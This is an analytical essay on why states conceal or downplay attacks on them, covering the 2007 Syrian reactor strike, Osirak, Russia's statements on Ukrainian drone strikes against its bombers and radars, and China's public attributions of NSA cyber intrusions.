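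On 19 September 2007 the Israeli opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in an interview that he had backed the raid, and in early October the military censor let Israeli newspapers report it as fact. But the target remained in doubt. Arms Control Wonk's *Did Israel Strike a Syrian Nuclear Facility?* (2007) answered "No", and according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, the IAEA's director general at the time was also sceptical. The reactor had not started up, so the bombing produced no radioactive fallout that neighbouring countries could have measured.

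In April 2008 American officials published photographs of the building and said they were highly confident it was a reactor. Under Carson's theory, exposure should have increased the pressure on Assad to retaliate. Syria denied the charge, pointing to Washington's mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons, and did not retaliate. That summer it was holding talks with Israel through Turkey. This is some evidence that silence had not been the main restraint on Assad. The evidence is limited, however, because seven months had passed since the strike, Israel still admitted nothing, and Syria could still deny that it had lost a reactor.

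Assad had already publicly acknowledged a bombing. In the BBC interview he claimed a right to respond, perhaps politically or "by other means", but said that a military response would serve Israel's agenda. His answer resembles the vague threats that Chinese citizens accepted in Weiss and Dafoe's experiments. A leader who controls the press may need less protection from public pressure to retaliate than Israel supposed.

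### What else Syria had to hide

Syria's breach of its nuclear obligations gave it a separate reason to hide the attack. If it had asked the UN to investigate the bombing, investigators would have wanted to see the ruins. They might then have looked for the fuel, the plant that made it and the site intended for reprocessing. The discoveries of 2026 strengthen this explanation because they show that Syria had far more to lose than a reactor Israel had already destroyed. However, the IAEA has not established when Syria made the fuel rods, so some may date from after the raid.

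Syria had also been hiding the reactor long before the attack. A photograph that a member state gave the IAEA supports the allegation that builders had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. Assad already had reason enough to lie in September 2007, because admitting the full extent of the attack would have meant giving up a secret he had kept for years.

The blame game, which Edwards and colleagues apply to this case, has no term for the harm a victim suffers when its accusation exposes its own wrongdoing. If e is this harm, a knowledgeable victim that blames a vulnerable attacker gets g − e, while one that stays quiet still gets −N. The victim therefore accuses the attacker only if e is less than g + N. If g is 6 and N is 2, a victim that would lose more than 8 from exposure stays quiet even though blame would hurt the attacker. An attacker that has discovered the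 wrongdoing can predict this silence, so a state that builds an illegal facility loses some of the protection that the threat of public blame would otherwise give it.

North Korea's role gave Syria another reason for secrecy. American officials said that the two countries had cooperated on nuclear matters for more than a decade, though they had only medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build al-Kibar. A former director at Syria's weapons research centre said in 2026 that North Korea had supplied most of the expertise and design. North Korea had also long supplied Syria's missile program, so Assad had a relationship to protect. In September 2007 North Korea was negotiating with the United States and four other countries over its own nuclear program, and Bush warned on 20 September that the talks would fail if it was spreading nuclear technology.

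Military weakness explains Assad's restraint more simply, but it does not explain the false story. Zisser argues that despite his threats, Assad feared a confrontation and was unwilling to bear the consequences. A former Syrian information minister similarly said in The Christian Science Monitor's *In raid's wake, Syria turns defensive*, "we win with peace, we lose with war". But a weak state can still denounce its attacker, and may need sympathy more than a strong one.

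Fear of escalation might explain Syria's statements in the first few weeks, but it does not explain well why Syria stonewalled inspectors years later, when nobody expected a war over the raid. The need to hide the program explains both. Syria's conduct does not show whether it wanted to hide its own breach or North Korea's part in it, because clearing the site removed evidence of both.

The motives also reinforced one another. By denying that he had a reactor, Assad avoided both an inspection and any obligation to avenge its loss. Either motive alone might have been enough to make him lie, and the record of a single attack cannot rule that out.

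The killing of Suleiman on 1 August 2008 illustrates the difficulty. A sniper shot him at a resort on the Syrian coast, and two days later the American embassy in Damascus called Israel the most obvious suspect. The embassy suggested that Syria might not be sure who was responsible and, even if it was sure, might be reluctant to accuse Israel during the Turkish-brokered talks. A second cable reported that Syria's leaders disagreed about whether to end the talks if Israel had killed him. This looks like the domestic pressure that Carson describes. But an accusation would also have drawn attention to Suleiman's work, which included the reactor.

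### The open strike on Osirak

Unlike the Syrian reactor, the Iraqi reactor that Israel attacked in 1981 was a declared facility, and Israel took credit for the strike. On 7 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had placed under IAEA safeguards. Israel announced the attack the next day. Iraq complained to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned Israel on 19 June and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq did not retaliate militarily, and it fired no missiles at Israel until the 1991 Gulf War.

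Iraq's complaint supports the idea that Syria was protecting an illegal program. Iraq could invite the world to look at its reactor and present itself as having followed the rules. Iran likewise wrote to the UN in 2021 about the attack on Natanz, a declared plant. Syria complained about the violation of its airspace, which it could do without mentioning the reactor. Still, Iraq had less choice about speaking, because Israel had announced the attack and French technicians worked at the site.

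Osirak also shows that an attacker can boast of destroying a reactor without starting a war. Makovsky attributed Assad's restraint to the "zone of denial" that Israel's silence gave him. The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* objected that the same method could not work against Iran, whose nuclear program was already public. Iraq had no zone of denial either, because its reactor was well known and Israel had claimed the strike, but it did not go to war with Israel.

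Iraq was less likely to retaliate than Syria, however. It had been fighting Iran since September 1980 and had no border with Israel. Syria was at peace, faced Israeli troops across the Golan and had missiles ready. A single peaceful outcome is also weak evidence of how large the risk was. If an open strike carries a 30 per cent chance of war, seven out of ten such strikes will, on average, pass without one. Osirak is therefore evidence against the belief that openly claiming a strike makes war nearly certain, but it is compatible with the view that Israel's silence in 2007 usefully lowered the odds. Even if silence had cut the risk from 30 per cent to 10, peace would still have been the more likely result without it.

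Israel's October 2003 attack on Syria itself is a closer comparison. After a suicide bombing in Haifa, Israel openly bombed a Palestinian training camp a few kilometres from Damascus. Assad took the matter to the Security Council and did not strike back. He had lost much less than a reactor, and he had not yet seen Hezbollah fight Israel's army to a standstill, which seems to have made him bolder. But he had already shown that he could absorb a public humiliation from Israel without going to war.

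## Russia's accounts of Ukrainian strikes on its strategic forces

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has had to explain damage to its warships, bomber bases and radars. Ukraine usually claims these attacks and often films them, and commercial satellites photograph the results. Published evidence contradicted some Russian accounts within a day, whereas Syria denied for years that it had lost a reactor. The Russian accounts show that a government can still benefit from downplaying an attack it cannot hide.

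### Accidents and debris in 2022

On the evening of 13 April 2022, Ukrainian officials said missiles had hit the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Within hours Russia's defence ministry announced that a fire had set off ammunition on board. The next day it said the ship had sunk under tow in stormy weather. An American defence official soon confirmed that two Ukrainian missiles had struck the ship, and photographs that appeared a few days later showed it burnt and listing in fairly calm water. The ministry first said the whole crew was safe, but on 22 April, after relatives began asking in public about missing conscripts, it reported one sailor dead and 27 missing.

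The ministry gave a similar account after explosions at the Saky air base in occupied Crimea on 9 August 2022. It said that aviation munitions had detonated and that no aircraft had been damaged. Satellite images published the next day contradicted this, showing at least seven wrecked aircraft. Ukraine's air force counted nine, but Kyiv did not openly take responsibility until September. A week after the Saky explosions, the ministry attributed a blast at an ammunition depot elsewhere in Crimea to sabotage.

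By December, when drones reached two bomber bases deep inside Russia, the ministry no longer blamed accidents. It said that day that air defences had shot the drones down, that falling debris had slightly damaged the skin of two aircraft, and that three servicemen had died. Ukrainian drones damaged at least two Tu-95MS bombers the same year at Engels, one of the two bases, according to *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025). The Tu-95MS can carry nuclear cruise missiles and has launched conventional ones at Ukraine throughout the war. Outsiders could count the wrecks at Saky in satellite images, but they could not easily tell whether a bomber had only skin damage or serious internal damage.

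### Radars in 2024 and bombers in 2025

In late May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two early-warning radars, which Russia relies on to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Satellite images showed apparent damage at the radar near Armavir in southern Russia but no clear damage at the other, near Orsk. The defence ministry published no account of damage at either site, which was the closest Russia came to full concealment in these cases. Within days, however, a Russian senator, Dmitry Rogozin, acknowledged the Armavir attack and blamed the United States.

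The attack of 1 June 2025, which Ukraine called Operation Spiderweb, was much harder to ignore. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones into Russia and launched them from trucks parked near air bases. According to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, they used 117 drones against five bases.

The same day, the defence ministry called the operation a terrorist attack by Kyiv. It said that its forces had repelled the attack at three bases, but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire at the other two, in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions. It reported no casualties and said that the authorities had detained some of the people involved. Four days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would restore them.

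Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Outside counts were lower but still far more than "several". Missile Matters reports that analysts at Jane's, a defence intelligence company, confirmed at least 22 aircraft destroyed or heavily damaged. The Atlantic Council put the number destroyed at a dozen or more, and Starchak's count includes at least seven Tu-95MS bombers. He cites a Financial Times estimate that the drones destroyed or damaged about 20 per cent of Russia's operationally ready long-range aviation.

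Some of the gap comes from whether accounts count damaged aircraft as destroyed. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* gives the Ukrainian assessment as at least ten bombers destroyed and 41 planes damaged in all, while other accounts treat all 41 as destroyed. Footage from a drone's camera can't settle the question because it ends before impact and doesn't show whether the aircraft will fly again.

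Russia's defense ministry said that the attack on the Ivanovo base had failed, but footage that Ukraine released three days later showed drones reaching A-50 radar aircraft parked there.

### The bombers at Engels in 2026

The most important strikes on Russia's strategic forces since Spiderweb are probably two at Engels in the summer of 2026. Ukraine's raid on the Savasleyka air base that November may have hit more aircraft, but those were fighters and fighter-bombers. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, drawing on The Telegraph, reports that satellite images show one Tu-95 without its tail after an attack on 19 July and another with a badly damaged right wing after an attack on 28 August. Analysts thought neither was likely to return to service. Militarnyi's *Satellite Images Confirm Damage to Tu-95MS Bomber in Engels* (2026) carried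 a satellite image of the second bomber on the day it was attacked.

Moscow does not appear to have commented on either aircraft. Officials' statements about other raids on the town that summer suggest how they now handle such attacks. After drones struck on the night of 2 August, the regional governor, Roman Busargin, reported damage to "civilian infrastructure" in Saratov and Engels and probable injuries (Шевченко, *В результате атаки БПЛА в Саратове и Энгельсе повреждены гражданские объекты*, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff listed the Engels airfield among that night's targets (24 Канал, *Аеродром "Енгельс", НПЗ та нафтобаза*, 2026).

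Busargin may have told the truth. After officials made a similar statement about a raid on 16 July, Радио Свобода's *Целью атаки дронов в Энгельсе мог быть военный аэродром* reported that a drone had hit a residential building but that the airfield may have been the target. A regional governor also has little authority to discuss a military base. But someone who heard only his statement would think that Ukraine was attacking homes and would not know that bombers were parked nearby. Iran's first statements about Stuxnet similarly drew attention to Bushehr and away from Natanz.

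The table sorts the official accounts by type. The first two are partial concealment in Baram's terms, and the statements of December 2022 and June 2025 combine public attribution with downplaying.

| Attack | First official account | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| *Moskva*, April 2022 | Within hours | Accident: fire and exploding ammunition |
| Saky, August 2022 | Same day | Accident: exploding munitions, no aircraft damaged |
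| Bomber bases, December 2022 | Same day | Attack repelled, minor damage from debris |
| Early-warning radars, May 2024 | None from the ministry | Silence |
| Bomber bases, June 2025 | Same day | Attack admitted, damage understated |
| Engels bombers, July and August 2026 | None found | Silence about the bombers; civilian damage reported after other raids |

Over these four years, official statements became harder to disprove. The claim that no aircraft was damaged at Saky was specific, and one set of images refuted it. In June 2025 the ministry did not give the number or types of the burning aircraft, and in 2026 officials seem to have said nothing about the bombers. The ministry may have learned from having its Saky claim refuted. But drone raids had also become routine by 2026, and it may have stopped describing each one for that reason.

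### A threat that the target published itself

Unlike Iran and Syria, Russia has published the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, which gives it a reason to downplay these attacks. Putin approved the current doctrine in November 2024. One condition in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), is a strike on vital government or military sites whose disruption "would undermine its nuclear forces’ response actions". The 2020 version contained much the same clause, so the condition was already in force when drones reached Engels and the radars.

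If Russia announced that an attack had crippled part of its nuclear forces, people would ask why it had not acted on its warning that it could respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. It would then have to escalate or accept that others would take its threats less seriously. By describing the damage as minor, Russia can maintain that no attack has met its condition for nuclear use.

Early-warning radars fit the clause better than bombers do, because losing them could delay Russia's response to a missile attack. The ministry said less about the radars than about the earlier targets, which is consistent with this motive. But it also had less to explain, because the drones caused no large fires that people in nearby towns could film.

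The 2024 doctrine added another condition: reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing the Russian border. The Spiderweb drones took off inside Russia, and the ministry said they had come from close to the airfields. It may have said so only to excuse its air defences, but its account also kept the attack outside the wording of that condition.

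Some commentators concluded that Russia's threats were hollow. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s thickest “red line” just went up in smoke* (2025) argued this within a week of Spiderweb. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* likewise stresses that Kyiv attacked even though Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic assets could provoke a nuclear response.

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has made the problem worse. Before the doctrine's 2024 revision, he warned that Ukrainian attacks with Western weapons on missile launch sites would risk a nuclear response under paragraph 19, Reuters reported. In a November 2026 article, he wrote that when the doctrine's conditions arise, the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons, according to Коммерсантъ's *Медведев назвал условие использования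 ядерного оружия Россией* (2026). The doctrine imposes no such duty. It sets conditions under which nuclear use is possible and leaves the decision to the president.

In the same article, Medvedev also gave grounds for restraint. Lenta.ru's *Медведев объяснил неприменение Россией ядерного оружия в ходе СВО* (2026) quotes him as saying that events in Ukraine had not yet created a "direct necessity" for nuclear weapons, and that the president weighs whether a response is proportionate to the harm actually done. By that standard, Russia can justify restraint more easily if it admits less damage.

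But Medvedev's argument also gives Russia less reason to hide attacks. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (Скуратов, 2026) summarises an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which reports that Medvedev said Ukrainian and Western actions had already created situations in which the doctrine permitted nuclear use. A government that can say it was entitled to use nuclear weapons but chose not to does not have to deny that the line was crossed. This position is hard to reconcile with his claim that the president is obliged to act. His threats may be aimed mainly at Western governments, and the institute thinks they are meant to make the West restrain Ukraine.

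### Analysts who think the conditions were never met

Several specialists argue that the bomber strikes did not come near the nuclear threshold. They discuss nuclear use, not Moscow's press statements, but if they are right, Russia broke no promise by not responding with nuclear weapons and so had no such failure to cover up.

In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, says the attack threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its ability to retaliate, because bombers play "at best a supporting role" in a retaliatory strike. Missile Matters estimates that bombers make up only about 10 per cent of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles. Bombers are slow to launch and easy to destroy on the ground, so Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles for retaliation. Starchak adds that Russia has used its bombers in conventional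 wars, first in Syria and then in Ukraine. In his view, they became legitimate targets, and attacking them no longer carries a risk of nuclear retaliation.

These arguments make a nuclear response implausible, but the lack of one is still somewhat embarrassing for Russia. Its threat looks empty if other governments and the Russian public thought it covered attacks on the bombers, and few of them will have studied what share of the warheads bombers carry. Starchak himself writes that Russian military planners continued to assume that an attack on the bombers was unlikely because it could supposedly provoke a nuclear response. If the planners believed that, it would be understandable for ordinary Russians to believe it too.

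Russia's statements in 2022 are stronger evidence against the nuclear motive. It disguised the attacks on the *Moskva* and the Saky air base as accidents, although neither the ship nor the aircraft at Saky belonged to its strategic nuclear forces. When drones hit nuclear bombers later that year, it admitted an attack the same day. Other motives must therefore be enough to produce a false story. Saky is a partial exception, because three weeks earlier Medvedev had threatened Ukraine with "Judgement Day" if it attacked Crimea. Blaming careless handling of munitions spared Moscow from explaining why it had not carried out the threat.

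A state could avoid this trap by keeping its threats vague, and Russia's nuclear doctrine lists unpredictability among its principles. The president alone judges whether an attack has undermined the nuclear forces' ability to respond, so Moscow can almost always say that it has not. A precise threat, such as Medvedev's about Crimea, may deter better but leaves the state fewer options when someone ignores it.

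### Pride, commanders and damage assessment

The need to protect morale and prestige explains more of the cases than the nuclear doctrine does, because it applies to the loss of a flagship as well as a bomber. Starchak calls nuclear weapons the main symbol of Russia's global greatness and describes Spiderweb as a blow to the Kremlin's pride. In April 2022, Russia may have found it less embarrassing to blame the loss of the *Moskva* on a fire than to admit that Ukraine, which it had expected to defeat quickly, had sunk the ship.

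Commanders had their own reasons to keep the damage vague. After the attacks on Engels in 2022, military leaders talked about building shelters for aircraft. According to Starchak, the defence minister did not publicly promise them until July 2024, and a few days before Spiderweb, officials showed him a model of a fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. After the earlier attacks, the air force had moved some bombers to the Belaya and Olenya bases, where they were parked in the open when drones struck in June 2025. A frank account of the losses would have led to questions about who had made these decisions. Base commanders may also have understated the damage to their superiors, in which case the ministry may have believed some of what it published.

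Russia had less reason to hide the damage from its attacker than governments did in the wartime cases of the V-weapons and balloon bombs, because Ukraine had its own video as well as satellite images. Ukraine could not see whether Russia could repair the aircraft, which was the subject of Ryabkov's assurance. The Tu-95 has been out of production since 1992, so complete recovery is doubtful, but mechanics might still use parts from one wreck to repair another.

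Russia has tried harder to mislead the attacker before a strike than after it. *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026) describes the raid on Savasleyka, a base for MiG-31 jets that carry Kinzhal missiles. Satellite images had earlier shown fake MiG-31s painted on the tarmac and tyres piled on the real ones. Ukraine said it hit five aircraft, and Moscow did not comment. Pro-war Russian bloggers mocked the painted aircraft, so Russians who follow the war closely learned of the failure despite the official silence.

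### When Russia calls an attack terrorism

Russia does not always play attacks down. In October 2022, a truck bomb damaged the bridge to Crimea. Putin accused Ukraine's secret services of terrorism the next day, and a day later Russia launched missiles at cities across Ukraine. The publicity helped justify a reprisal, which is consistent with Schuessler's work on leaders who want to fight.

In June 2025 the Russian government called two sets of attacks terrorism but gave them very different prominence. Around the time of Spiderweb, explosions brought down bridges in the Bryansk and Kursk regions, killing at least seven civilians. On 4 June Putin denounced the bridge attacks as terrorism in a televised meeting and questioned whether Russia could negotiate with people who did such things. The deaths of train passengers made Ukraine look criminal, but he did not mention the burned bombers because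 their loss made Russia look weak.

Calling the airfield attack terrorism may also have helped Russia avoid applying its nuclear doctrine to it. Governments usually answer terrorism with arrests and limited reprisals, and the ministry had already announced detentions. The Eurasian Times reports that pro-Russian commentators still expected a ferocious response, and that the retaliatory strike looked so routine that military bloggers did not at first recognise it as retaliation. Understating the damage had not lowered their expectations, which fits Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that the amount of harm has little effect on support for retaliation.

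### What images and video leave open

Attackers' videos and satellite images have made it nearly impossible for Russia to deny an attack, but it can still dispute the attack's importance. One argument is that Ukraine hit aircraft that no longer flew. In support, the Eurasian Times article contends that an operational Tu-95MS would at least have leaked oil. But Missile Matters notes that some of the bombers were fuelled when the drones struck, so they were probably due to fly within a day.

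Both may be right about different aircraft. *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) reports an open-source count in which only 24 of 55 Tu-95s were still active. In that count, more bombers sat idle, some without propellers, than Ukraine had destroyed. If the 55 include the destroyed bombers, Ukraine had destroyed at most 15. Russia therefore had another weakness to hide, because any honest account of its losses would lead people to ask how many bombers had been fit to fly before the strikes.

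Ukraine has reasons to inflate the results. Its security service releases videos to advertise its success, including a compilation described in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* (Newdick, 2026). Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft, but outsiders confirm about half that number, so Moscow can point to the exaggeration without giving its own figure.

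Russia's deployments are better evidence of how seriously it took the strikes than its statements are. By Zoria's count, 22 of the 24 active Tu-95s were about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said in November 2026 that Russia was moving its bombers to protect them. But he added that they could fly back to European Russia within half a day and prepare for another attack.

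## China's move from silence to naming the United States

Since 2022, the Chinese government has accused the United States of a series of intrusions into computer networks. It had more freedom to stay silent than Russia, which had to explain wrecks that anyone could see in satellite images, because outsiders could not observe the intrusions China described.

### From complaint to accusation

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American surveillance, and Beijing joined other governments in condemning it. A chapter on the Chinese perspective in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the only time China's government had taken part in public attribution. The United States, meanwhile, indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014 and made many further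 accusations. Beijing usually denied these accusations and waited for the controversy to fade, according to OODA Loop's *China Keeps U.S. Cyber Operations in the News* (2022).

Chinese security companies accused American agencies of hacking before the Chinese government did. In 2020, Qihoo 360 blamed the CIA for hacking. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Researchers Detail Linux Backdoor of NSA-Linked Equation Group* describes a 50-page report that Pangu Lab published in early 2022 on malware it linked to the NSA. Schneier on Security's *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (2022) reports that Pangu noticed the hack in 2013 and made the link using NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers later leaked. Pangu may therefore have stayed silent for the first few years because it did not know who was responsible, but more than four years passed between the leak and the report.

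The government's first detailed accusation concerned Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. In June 2022 the university announced that staff and students had received malicious emails. On 5 September the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a government agency, blamed the NSA. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) noted that China had rarely disclosed specific attacks before. In Baram's terms, the case moved from disclosure without attribution to public attribution in under three months.

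In April 2025, police in Harbin offered a reward for three people who they said worked for the NSA. The police accused the three of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, held there that February, as well as critical networks and the technology company Huawei (Yuan, 2025, *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*). The police did not explain how they had obtained the names (Fortune, 2025).

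That August the Cyber Security Association of China said that American agencies had attacked two Chinese military companies. In one case, they had controlled a mail server from July 2022 to July 2023 and stolen data from it, according to CyberScoop. The association did not name the companies. Claims Journal (2025) describes it as a little-known body backed by the country's powerful internet regulator.

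### The attack on Beijing Time

The most detailed accusation came on 19 October 2025 from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It concerned the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time and supplies precise timing to power grids, banks, telecommunications companies and the armed forces. The centre is also building a ground-based timing system that could back up China's navigation satellites.

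*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) reports that, according to the ministry, the NSA began taking over staff members' phones on 25 March 2022 and used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from 18 April 2023. Between August 2023 and June 2024, the ministry said, the NSA used 42 specialised tools against the internal networks and tried to get into the new timing system.

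China's national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) published a technical account, *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* (2025), the same day. CNCERT said that in September 2022 the attackers took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone. They logged in to that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023. They then put software on the administrator's computer, and used it in 2024 to attack a firewall and the server that controlled internet access. The account dates the last theft to 13 July 2024, a few weeks after the ministry's chronology ends.

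CNCERT reached its figure of 42 tools by counting modules and malicious files as well as complete programs. It describes only three main programs. One kept a foothold on a machine, another built encrypted tunnels for communication, and the third stole data by loading up to 25 separate modules.

### The accusation in 2026

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains used by two Chinese hacking platforms. An FBI affidavit described operations since 2018 against targets including the Senate, NASA and hospitals (de Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More*). The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, replied by bringing up the time centre case, which he said exposed American "pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage in the future" (Global Times (2026), in *US statement lacks factual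 evidence and turns facts on their head*).

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article naming two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He said such capabilities posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. But Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China.

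### Why China began to speak

Western researchers most often explain the change as a response to American accusations. SentinelOne's *China's cyber revenge* (2024) traces the campaign to July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the European Union jointly condemned China's behaviour after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers. The state-run *Global Times* mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, neither time in connection with a particular hack. In 2022 it mentioned the agency 24 times in connection with hacking.

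The foreign ministry's August 2026 reply fits this explanation because it came within a day. Other cases fit less clearly. The time centre announcement came about two months after an August 2025 advisory in which more than a dozen countries blamed Chinese companies for spying. The United States accuses China so often that almost any Chinese announcement will follow an American accusation.

Trade disputes raise the same problem. An analyst quoted by Gizmodo treated the Harbin notice as part of Beijing's response to American tariffs. But an investigation that began with the Games in February might have finished in April anyway.

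China may also have become more confident about identifying attackers. According to the Chinese perspective in Levite and colleagues, accused states have less experience of attribution than the United States, which can draw on information from internet companies on its own territory. The Shadow Brokers' leak helped close this gap by giving Chinese investigators known NSA tools to compare with the malware they had found. SentinelOne, however, believes that Chinese companies had probably been writing such reports since at least 2016 and withholding them as a matter of policy. If so, greater confidence explains why China could accuse the NSA but not why it waited until 2022.

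Some of the announcements are also aimed at Chinese citizens. The Ministry of State Security opened a public WeChat account in 2023 and began publicising spy cases. In its statement on the time centre, the ministry reminded companies that run critical infrastructure of their duty to guard against spies and gave a hotline for reporting suspicions, according to *China finds “irrefutable evidence” of US NSA cyberattacks on time Authority* (Paganini, 2025). An official from the centre said on state television that a one-millisecond error could cause blackouts and a one-nanosecond error would put satellite positions out by 30 centimetres. The publicity advertised the ministry's usefulness and may have made people more careful.

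Weiss and Dafoe's experiments suggest that China's government can accuse the United States without being obliged to retaliate. China accompanied its accusations with wanted notices, protests and security advice, all of which it could issue with little effort or risk.

China is also addressing other countries. It hopes to change world opinion about Chinese hacking, SentinelOne consultant Dakota Cary told Dark Reading in *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking*. In 2022 it began publishing English-language articles alongside its technical reports. In July 2025 the Chinese company QiAnXin presented its findings on a group it calls NightEagle at a cyber defence conference in Malaysia, according to The Hacker News (2025). In its statement about the time centre, China also accused the United States of attacking Southeast Asia, Europe and South America, and of using bases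 in the Philippines and Japan. This has brought China little visible support. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that no ally issued a supporting statement, whereas Washington usually joins several other governments in accusing China.

### How strong the evidence is

The evidence from the university is circumstantial but fairly detailed. Lina Lau, a researcher who blogs as inversecos, compiled it from Chinese publications in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025). Investigators said that 98 per cent of the activity took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the American east coast, with none at weekends or on holidays such as Independence Day. Of the 41 tools they found, 16 matched tools in the Shadow Brokers' leak and 23 closely resembled leaked tools. One attacker also forgot to change a setting in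 a script, and the resulting error message revealed the name of a directory that the investigators associated with the NSA.

Anyone could have used the leaked tools by 2022, and a careful impostor could have worked American office hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) reports that some researchers doubted the accusation because it relied on a tool more than ten years old. The investigators said that the same tools had been used in break-ins at the university before the leak, which would be much better evidence, but they gave no details. They also hid parts of the internet addresses they attributed to the attackers. Lau stresses that no one has independently verified the account.

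Some later accusations had even less support. In July 2023 Chinese media said the United States had hacked seismic sensors at an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan. Seven months later SentinelOne could not find the technical report the story supposedly relied on. It concluded that since mid-2023 China had stopped offering technical evidence and only made allegations in state media. It suggested that secrecy laws prevent Chinese companies from publishing more.

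That criticism is now partly out of date. CNCERT's account of the time centre includes dates, descriptions of the software and addresses of servers that the attackers used. It describes one program as closely related to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, but with newer features, such as functions that imitate a user's clicks. But DanderSpritz was also among the tools in the Shadow Brokers' leak, so another group could have adapted it. The Record first wrote that China had offered no evidence in this case, then corrected its article. No private company outside China had supported the accusation when the article appeared.

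China replies that its evidence is solid and that Washington has never answered it. When asked about the time centre, the NSA said only that it "does not confirm nor deny" allegations about its operations, according to CyberScoop's *China's spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack*. When a reporter asked about Lau's work on the university, an NSA official criticised Chinese hacking and did not deny the charge, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Brown and Fazal found that accused states usually behave this way, so these responses are weak evidence about whether the accusations are true.

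Chinese analysts also point out that American accusers withhold evidence to protect their sources. OODA Loop defends Beijing on similar grounds and questions what it would gain by publishing technical data that showed Western agencies how it tracks them. This is a fair defence of keeping methods secret, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese perspective in the volume by Levite and colleagues, which argued that accusers must present persuasive evidence or the standard for accusations will fall. The Harbin notice does not meet that standard because it named three people without explaining how police had identified them.

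### When China knew

China's accounts conflict about when it discovered the attack on the time centre. The ministry said in its statement it had "recently" uncovered the case, but security officials said on state television that they had noticed the intrusion from the start and had repeatedly cut off the attackers (Li, Wang and Yang (2025), in *先后启用42款特种武器 “北京时间”遭美国网攻更多细节曝光*).

If officials noticed the intrusion in March 2022, they let the attackers read the phones of more than ten employees and move through the centre's network for over a year. They might have been studying the attackers, as the Office of Personnel Management did with its hacker in 2014. However, CNCERT writes that from August 2023 the attackers had to switch off a computer's antivirus software each time they started their main tool. A defender watching closely would have seen this, and letting it continue would have put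 the country's timekeeping at considerable risk. It seems more likely that officials discovered at least part of the intrusion late and later claimed to have been in control throughout.

How to classify China's silence before October 2025 depends on which account is correct. China fully concealed an attack it had known about for three and a half years if the television account is right, but it may not have known for most of that time if the ministry's is.

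### What the announcements admit

The table lists the main accusations and the result that Chinese officials or companies attributed to each attack. It includes NightEagle, whose activities a Chinese expert described in an August 2026 interview for *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026).

| Target and date of announcement | When the attack took place | Result according to China |
|---|---|---|
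| Defence university, September 2022 | Emails from about April 2022; earlier break-ins | Theft of research and network data |
| Earthquake centre, July 2023 | No technical report found | Intrusion into sensors |
| Winter Games and infrastructure, April 2025 | February 2025 for the Games | Attacks on networks; no lasting damage reported |
| Military company, August 2025 | July 2022 to July 2023 | Theft of data from a mail server |
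| National Time Service Center, October 2025 | March 2022 to July 2024 | Theft of data; sabotage prevented |
| Technology and defence organisations, August 2026 | Since 2023 | Theft of emails |

China does not admit in any of these announcements that an attack broke, delayed or corrupted a military or other strategic program. Nearly all of them concern spying, and the charge of sabotage at the time centre is about something that did not happen. The ministry listed communications failures, blackouts and failed space launches as possible consequences but reported none of them.

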